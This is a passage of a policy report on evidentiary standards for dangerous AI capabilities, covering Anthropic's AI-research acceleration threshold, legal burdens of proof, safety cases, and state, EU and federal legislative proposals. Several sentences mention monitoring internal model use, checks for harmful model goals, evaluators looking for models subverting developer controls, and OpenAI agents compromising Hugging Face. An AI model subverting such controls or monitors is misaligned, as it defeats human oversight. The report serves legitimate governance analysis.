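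Researchers need both labour and experiments to find these improvements. If the two are equally important, a simple model makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

Discovering improvements two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour if computing power for experiments stayed the same. Cotra raised the labour estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

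The agreement between these two figures is weaker support than it looks. Staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and METR regarded the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. If labour counted for three quarters of the process instead of half, the same speedup would need only about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

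Cotra's reading of the threshold does not depend on that calculation, but it does require accepting "about twice" as enough. The main estimate was slightly below two, and the estimate that included other developers' models was 1.4. Based on observations alone, Anthropic could reasonably have replied that it was not yet sure. Cotra's case is much stronger if forecasts count as evidence, because a company working at 1.9 times its old pace, with AI doing more of the work each month and no apparent bottleneck, should expect to pass two fairly soon.

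Predicting that AI progress will keep accelerating requires more evidence than claiming that it has already accelerated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, so Davidson rejected the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speedup, though it could still slow progress later.

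### The November filing and what followed

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Its original prospectus of 26 October warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the amendment is about the direction of the company's research, while the earlier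 document is about a single model. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

The policy's plans for this situation include recording all critical AI development work, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. They also include ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether Anthropic's models have acquired harmful goals, and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures deal with the danger that people lose track of the research, but they don't require Anthropic to slow it down.

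Anthropic had finished some related work before it declared the threshold met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The goal was for the system to match or outperform all the outside participants in the company's bug bounties for its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

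The immediate response to the declaration was modest. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

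A much larger step came on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), citing an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The same evidence may have contributed to the pause, but the timing alone does not show that the threshold caused it. The pause is also an odd response to this danger, because models speed up Anthropic's research when its own staff use them, whether or not customers can.

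### How long it takes to see a trend

The main argument for acting on expectations is that evidence arrives late. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year at the earlier pace. Suppose research suddenly speeds up by this much, but the first improved model takes four months to arrive. Suppose also that scores vary enough between models that nobody is confident the trend has changed until one scores six points above the old trend. The gap grows by 14 points a year, so this takes another five months. The developer then has its evidence nine months after research sped up, and has already made as much progress as would have taken about 17 months at the old pace.

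Including internal models shortens the delay. METR dated models from when most Anthropic employees could use them, and some had never been released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more. Part of that rise came from having more recent data.

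Outside testing may not fill the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models. Waiting for a clear observation assumes that one will eventually be available, which may become less likely each year.

### How forecasts go wrong

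Forecasts can badly underestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A developer that relied on such a forecast would have prepared too late. Forecasters can easily overestimate progress too. If most of the increase since late 2025 was a one-off jump from training a larger class of model, extending the trend would predict an acceleration that never arrives.

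A forecast is also easier to skew than a test result. A developer that wants to avoid an obligation can predict that progress will slow down, and one that wants attention or investment can predict that it will speed up. Anthropic had reasons to lean towards declaring the threshold met in November. A company that leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus may face lawsuits, and rapid progress appeals to some investors. Meeting the threshold carried fairly light obligations, whereas crossing one of the old thresholds could have forced a pause. Outsiders cannot check the November judgement without the forecasts behind it, although these incentives do not show that it was wrong.

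Some people would act only on what a tested model has done, not on forecasts or trends. This rule gives a developer and its critics the same facts to argue about, but it treats the period before the evidence arrives as safe, when the developer may not yet know whether it is.

### When a forecast is enough

The decision rule can account for this delay. In the earlier example, an unnecessary release delay would do 100 units of harm and a dangerous model would do 900, so delaying the release was justified if the probability that the model was dangerous was above 10%. Suppose the developer could instead wait for a test and, if it was positive, still prevent 90% of the model's harm. Acting on the forecast would then prevent only an extra 90 units, and the threshold would rise to 100/(100 + 90), or 53%. If waiting would leave time to prevent only 10% of the model's harm, acting early would prevent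 an extra 810 units, and the threshold would be 11%.

A forecast therefore deserves the most weight where observation would come too late. There is more reason to act on forecasts about the pace of AI research than on forecasts about a chatbot's tendency to give bad medical advice, which a developer can observe and correct as it happens. The same reasoning favours preparation over restriction. Like the adviser who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine until it was needed, a developer can build monitoring and security early and wait for stronger evidence before halting, as long as that evidence will arrive in time.

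A developer should start preparing once the time before it could cross a capability threshold is no longer than the time preparation takes. Suppose a monitoring system takes six months to build, and the developer expects to cross the threshold in eight months, give or take three. The crossing could come in five months, so the developer should start building now. If it waited until it was certain of the date, it would have too little time to finish.

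Developers could also make their forecasts easier to check by writing them down, with numbers and dates, before training the models they apply to. If Anthropic's index continued at the new pace, it would rise by about 14 or 15 points in six months, compared with seven or eight at the old pace. A gap that large should be visible even with some noise in the scores. Anthropic has already given METR its forecasts of a future model's results, so it could publish them once that model is out and the details are less useful to competitors.

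## Who must prove what, and who decides

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not yet doubled its pace of progress, while METR thought it plausibly had. Anthropic's judgement stood until November, because its safety policy lets the company decide whether it has met its own thresholds. When evidence is inconclusive, the outcome usually depends on earlier rules about which side has to prove its case and who decides whether it has.

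### Burdens and standards of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither proves its case, and the standard of proof determines how much the side with the burden has to show. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer can release the model if critics have to show danger with 95% confidence, but not if the developer has to show safety with 95% confidence. With a 95% standard, the burden would decide every case where the chance of danger is between 5% and 95%, which probably includes most dangerous capability findings. With a 50% standard, it would matter only in a tie.

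US courts use several standards of proof.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability | What the probability implies about the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | Missing an offender is 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search | 45% | A miss is 1.2 times as bad |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% | The errors are equally bad |
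| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights | 75% | A wrongful ruling is 3 times as bad as a miss |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | A wrongful conviction is 9 times as bad |

Courts rarely attach numbers to these phrases. The figure for preponderance follows from its definition. The other percentages are rounded averages from a survey of federal judges that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. The last column applies the decision rule to all of these percentages.

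Even the lowest of these is far above the thresholds in the earlier examples, which were 0.3% for filters and 10% for a delay. Criminal courts require such strong proof because a mistake can put an innocent person in prison, which is much worse than adding unnecessary filters.

### Leaded petrol and benzene

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The law allowed it to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Nobody disputed that large doses of lead are poisonous, but refiners and lead manufacturers argued that the EPA had not proved that lead from car exhausts harmed anyone. Several kinds of study suggested that it did, but none was conclusive.

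A panel of appeal judges rejected the EPA's order, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The majority held that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt, and that a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify action. Where a law is precautionary and the science is uncertain, the majority would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

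In a footnote, the majority contrasted the 95% certainty they thought scientists require with the 51% that is enough in a civil lawsuit. They misread the p-value in a common way, but they were right that a regulator doesn't have to adopt the conventions of a scientific journal. Congress later endorsed their approach by changing the law to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

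Four years later, in the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court was stricter with OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve. The court struck down the new limit, also by five to four. Four justices supported the main opinion, which required OSHA to show first that it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit left workers facing a "significant risk". In the justices' examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

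The Benzene ruling therefore separates how large a risk must be from how sure the regulator must be that it exists. That makes the standard clear, but it can give strange results when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills one worker in ten, and that otherwise it is harmless. The expected toll is 40 deaths per 1,000 workers, yet under a literal reading of the test the regulator could not act, because a significant risk is not "more likely than not". The regulator could regulate a chemical with a 60% chance of killing one worker in 1,000, although the expected toll is only 0.6 deaths. The reasoning in *Ethyl* avoids this problem because it combines probability and severity, as the decision rule does. This also makes it better suited to dangerous capability findings, which often concern a modest chance of enormous harm.

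The justices in the Benzene case did not require scientific certainty and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions. OSHA did the missing analysis, estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and reinstated the stricter limit in 1987. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths.

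### New drugs and old chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show that it is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. For most industrial chemicals, the burden of proof is on the regulator instead. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals in use, and the EPA could restrict one only by showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk". In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the asbestos ban that the agency had spent ten years preparing.

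The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A drug company pays for large trials because it can't sell the drug without them. A chemical company had reason to avoid testing, because the EPA generally needed some evidence of a possible risk before it could order tests, and a company that had run no tests had no evidence to hand over. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required the agency to make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to prove the risk.

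US federal law treats AI developers more like chemical companies, in that it doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe before release. Many run expensive tests anyway, but a developer that tests less thoroughly is less likely to find something it would have to act on.

### Safety cases

One way to reverse the burden of proof is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

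A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI developers typically use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment). Inability arguments become harder to make as models pass more tests for dangerous abilities, so developers increasingly have to show that their safeguards work.

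Writing the argument out exposes its weak points. If an argument depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. A developer that is confident about each claim might otherwise not notice how much doubt remains about the whole argument.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", which made preparing the safety case a paperwork exercise.

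The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this is a predictable result of asking people to show that a system is safe, because they look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She wants them to look for ways the system could fail instead. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes a compromise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer would state its safety claims, and outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove them. Apollo based this proposal partly on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

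### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale help with weapons. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the code promises to "only proceed" with a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and an inconclusive assessment should stop it from proceeding. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that don't bring out everything the model can do, and for later improvements.

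But developers define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and the code does not specify how confident they must be that a model is below a tier. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code calls for "purposive interpretation", so a developer could not easily defend a reading that defeated the aim of reducing risk. Developers could still defend a wide range of standards.

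The Act itself has something closer to a scale of evidence. A panel of scientists can alert the European Commission if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can require safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the most drastic step, withdrawing a model, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and will probably have to decide what the phrases mean case by case.

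California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it leaves each developer to decide how strong the evidence must be that a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer could comply by promising to act only on statistically significant results.

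SB 53 does constrain how developers describe the evidence, because it bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic supported the law partly because it thought competition might otherwise tempt developers to disclose less. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers have a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

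New York came close to adopting a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that established a "reasonable belief" that one had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban on release. It takes effect in January 2027. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that Illinois legislators have gone further than both states by passing SB 315, a bill that requires independent audits. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but has to supply an evidence standard if the framework doesn't contain one.

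### Two bills with the same threshold

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It uses California's numbers to define catastrophic risk. LegiScan (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since July.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a finished technical assessment. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise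 unlawful.

This matches the strength of the evidence to the length of the restriction, much as drug regulators do, and the expiry dates guard against a provisional measure becoming permanent by default. But the bill does not define "adequate", and "imminent" could exclude many dangerous capability findings. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4, for example, concerned what the model might help someone do at some unknown time. For dangers that are not imminent, the bill would require the largest developers to be assessed by licensed outside auditors. The auditors would apply a test close to the decision rule, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

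In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill used the same numbers for deaths and damage and also required the risk to be imminent. But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

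Calvin's objection is strong. A judge who counted only the harm from a false alarm (C_F) would never have a reason to act, because the threshold C_F/(C_F + C_M) is 100% when the harm from a missed danger (C_M) is set to zero. A sensible judge would consider both harms anyway, but a law about catastrophic risk should not rely on judges doing so. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's section on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

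### The proposals of late 2026

Dario Amodei's broader proposal of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI improving itself without people, and control over the industry's overall pace. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary decisions.

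This power would cover much more than the one in the leaked draft, since the risk would not have to be imminent. But "unacceptable" describes how much risk is too much, and Amodei does not specify how sure the government must be that the risk is that high. That would have to be settled in the administrative process. In June he had compared the testing he wanted with the inspections that aircraft must pass, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An aircraft that has not passed inspection cannot fly, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer.

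Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by developers and qualified outsiders. Governments would respond first by requesting information and further tests, then by adding safeguards and conditions on deployment, and in extreme cases by restricting computing power or taking stronger public control. Microsoft also wants countries to adopt compatible evidence standards so that they can rely on each other's tests, but the paper's summary does not propose a standard.

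| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, on "adequate evidence" | A provisional order can last up to 45 days, then the developer may proceed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may proceed |
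| Amodei | Government | "Unacceptable risk" | Left open |
| Microsoft | Government | Left open | Left open |

Mandatory testing does not by itself put the burden of proof on the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have to test each model but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staffing. US drug law once similarly let a new drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress replaced the automatic approval with a rule that the FDA must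 approve each drug.

### Interested insiders and uninformed outsiders

The decision rule shows why self-assessment is a problem even when a developer is honest. In the earlier example, an unnecessary delay does 100 units of harm and a dangerous model does 900, so the threshold for delay is 10%. Suppose the developer bears all the harm from the delay but only a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, because most victims are strangers who will never recover damages. Its own threshold is then 100/(100 + 180), or about 36%. A regulator can have the opposite bias. If officials take the blame for every disaster but bear only a tenth of the harm from a needless delay, their threshold is 10/(10 + 900), or about 1%.

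Developers have few internal checks on this bias. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety policies, and seven got zero for involving internal auditors. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one careless company is enough to put the public at risk.

Outsiders have less reason to favour the developer but usually see much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Some dangers arise while the company uses the model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo adds that outside tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging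 Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Companies began giving independent evaluators internal access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, as it did with METR's study of Anthropic's research pace.

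OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which helps readers judge how far to trust a reassuring report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the four organisations that OpenAI chose but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

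Evaluators need the company's consent for all this access, and being paid by the company can make them even less independent. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The second group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

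This is good evidence against the leaked Anthropic draft, which let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that such auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have a licence and show that they are independent of the industry. That should help, and it would help more if the government also assigned auditors to developers. The US has only about five frontier developers, so the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government team could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new market of private firms.

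### Objections to strong regulation

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the burden of an "aggressive auditing regime" and of requirements to share data. The concern about data is reasonable, because every outsider with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them. Cost is a weaker objection, because the FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

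Others have constitutional doubts. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed an earlier bill, Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning government censorship of speech before publication. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, dismissed this as a predictable reaction from Cato. But courts treat some computer code as speech, and they require the government to meet a demanding standard before it can stop publication. A rule that made developers prove safety before publishing a model's weights would invite a constitutional challenge, though an order based on specific evidence about one model would be easier to defend.

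Officials could also misuse the power to block models. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch had targeted it. If so, the company had some reason to want a court involved. The FRONTIER Act offers other protections, including written reasons, published criteria for lifting an order and a right to see the government's evidence. But a developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, so a hostile official could halt a model for up to 45 days on thin evidence.

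The economic objection is that making developers prove safety would delay useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the US market, with little benefit to patients. Critics replied that the number had been falling before the law and that the easiest discoveries might already have been made. His general point holds, because people who die waiting for a treatment are less visible than people killed by a bad drug.

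Opponents also worry that slowing American companies would let China catch up. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and better security for model weights. This would succeed only if the controls worked and the US government wanted the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan to make AI legislation a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

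## How AI evidence could be graded

If a law lets a government act on "adequate evidence", someone still has to decide what is adequate. A grading scheme would give regulators and developers a shared scale for that decision. Graders would rate the strength of the evidence and the size of the danger separately, then look up the action agreed in advance for that pair of ratings. Separate ratings make it harder to treat weak evidence as strong because it concerns a pandemic, or to treat a minor danger as urgent because it is well proven. The cancer agency's groups rank only the strength of evidence, without measuring the danger or recommending action.

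### How medicine grades evidence

The most widely used scheme for grading evidence in medicine is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and the World Health Organization uses it for its guidelines. Graders rate the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high, while observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, start at low. Graders then lower the rating for any of five weaknesses, all of which have appeared in AI testing.

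| Weakness | Example in medicine | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Patients knew which drug they were taking | Some people in OpenAI's GPT-4 group never used the model |
| Imprecision | The trial had few patients | Los Alamos had five people per group |
| Inconsistency | Similar trials disagree | Novices gained a lot at a computer but not clearly in a laboratory |
| Indirectness | Researchers tested healthier people than doctors will treat | Anthropic graded written plans, not weapons |
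| Publication bias | A company hid its unfavourable trials | Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of research |

Graders can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies. An effect that at least doubles a risk can add one level, and a fivefold effect can add two. Hill's nickel workers died of lung cancer at 16 times the expected rate, so the evidence could move from low to high without a trial.

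A panel then decides how strongly to recommend a treatment by weighing its benefits, harms and costs and what patients want. Weak evidence usually leads to a weak recommendation, but GRADE allows exceptions when a life is at stake. If a patient on a blood thinner is bleeding into the brain, a panel can strongly recommend reversing the drug even if the evidence is low-certainty. The decision rule gives the same answer, because a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

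### What would have to change for AI

Without changes, GRADE would give most dangerous capability findings nearly the same rating. Active Site's trial would start at high and drop to low, losing one level for imprecision and one because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. GRADE would rate benchmarks and expert opinion low or very low. Nobody can ethically test the real harm, so almost every finding would be rated down for indirectness.

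GRADE also puts randomised trials at the top, which suits questions about average effects. But some AI evaluations test whether a model can do something at all. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a real program and breaks in, nobody needs a comparison group to show that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a completed task conclusively shows that the ability is present and sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but that a failed task sets no upper bound.

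Graders need to rate evidence of danger and evidence of safety separately, because poor elicitation is a reason to distrust a low score but not a high one. GRADE includes a limited version of this idea, since graders can raise a rating if the known biases would have hidden the effect. For AI, it would have to be a central rule.

The last change is to add an expiry date, because developers replace their models every few months and users build better tools for the existing ones, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same after approval.

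### STREAM

Nobody can grade a test that its developer has barely described. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, with six groups of criteria, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits advised on its development.

| Group | What the developer should report |
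|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how graders marked them and how often the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on and how testers sought its best performance |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
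| Baseline | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for analysis before release and any notable disagreements |

OpenAI gave no expert score for the pathogen questions in its o1-preview tests, a gap these criteria would have exposed. Righetti, who criticised those tests, is STREAM's corresponding author, and Bommasani, who had called for a high evidentiary standard in AI policy, is a co-author. People can evidently agree on what a developer should disclose even when they disagree about how much evidence should trigger action.

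Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave these out of the public version, show them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues are clear that it doesn't measure the quality of the test. A developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a useless ten-question quiz, so a good STREAM score is best treated as an entry requirement for grading.

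### Declare and Justify

A test can be well designed and well reported and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions connecting their tests to their safety claims, defend each one and submit the defence to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

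For an existing model, they identify three main assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that any model able to do the dangerous task would also succeed at the test task, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. In Active Site's trial, for example, the second assumption would be that anyone able to make a virus with a model's help could also complete the core workflow. This would be false if there were an easier way to make the virus that didn't require those skills.

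Claims about future models need more assumptions. A developer that watches for early warning signs assumes that the signs always appear before the dangerous ability, and that the gap in computing power between the two is large enough for someone to notice in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify the second assumption. They are somewhat more hopeful about misuse of existing models, because evaluators can try to match what a human attacker would know. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for models acting on their own, which might find methods no person would consider.

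They would halt development if a model were too dangerous or if its developer could not justify the assumptions. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so their rule would probably stop the leading developers now. This is the strong precautionary standard again, and a halt would have the drawbacks Sunstein identifies. The list of assumptions is useful even without a halt, because a grader could lower the rating of a safety claim for each assumption the developer fails to defend, and a regulator could decide separately what to do.

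### A scheme for incidents

The closest AI equivalent of GRADE concerns harm after release. In their work on incident trends, Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates into four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert estimates and abstention. They abstain if experts cannot agree or the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They give an overall conclusion the same confidence as its weakest input, so precise data on how many people use a chatbot cannot make up for a guess about how often it harms them.

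The option to abstain is worth copying because a grader who can write "no grade" is less likely to present missing evidence as weak evidence of danger or as mild reassurance. The grading tiers don't transfer directly to tests before release, though, because a developer that abstained would still have to decide whether to release the model.

### An illustrative scale

The following scale is this report's illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. Graders would apply it to a specific claim, such as "this model can substantially help novices make a known virus".

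| Grade | Evidence that the claim is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hint | A benchmark score or trend that a dangerous model would probably show | ChatGPT agent's gains on hard biology questions |
| 2. Expert judgement | Specialists who examined the model without its safeguards think it has the ability | Deloitte's assessment of Claude Opus 4 |
| 3. Controlled comparison | People with the model clearly outperform people without it | Amazon's result for radiological weapons |
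| 4. Demonstration | The model, or someone using it, does the dangerous thing or a harmless equivalent | Astra finding and using two unreported software flaws |
| 5. Observed harm | People have suffered the harm outside a test | Deepfake scams |

The claim gets the highest grade that any line of evidence reaches. Graders lower a line of evidence by one grade if the test was far from the real danger, or if nobody outside the developer could check the result. A reassuring test lowers the overall grade only if it had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Without that condition, a developer could cancel an expert warning by running a tiny trial.

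A grade describes the kind of evidence behind a finding, which graders can often agree on even when they can't agree on a probability. Graders who can estimate the probability should report it along with the grade.

### Grade, severity and action

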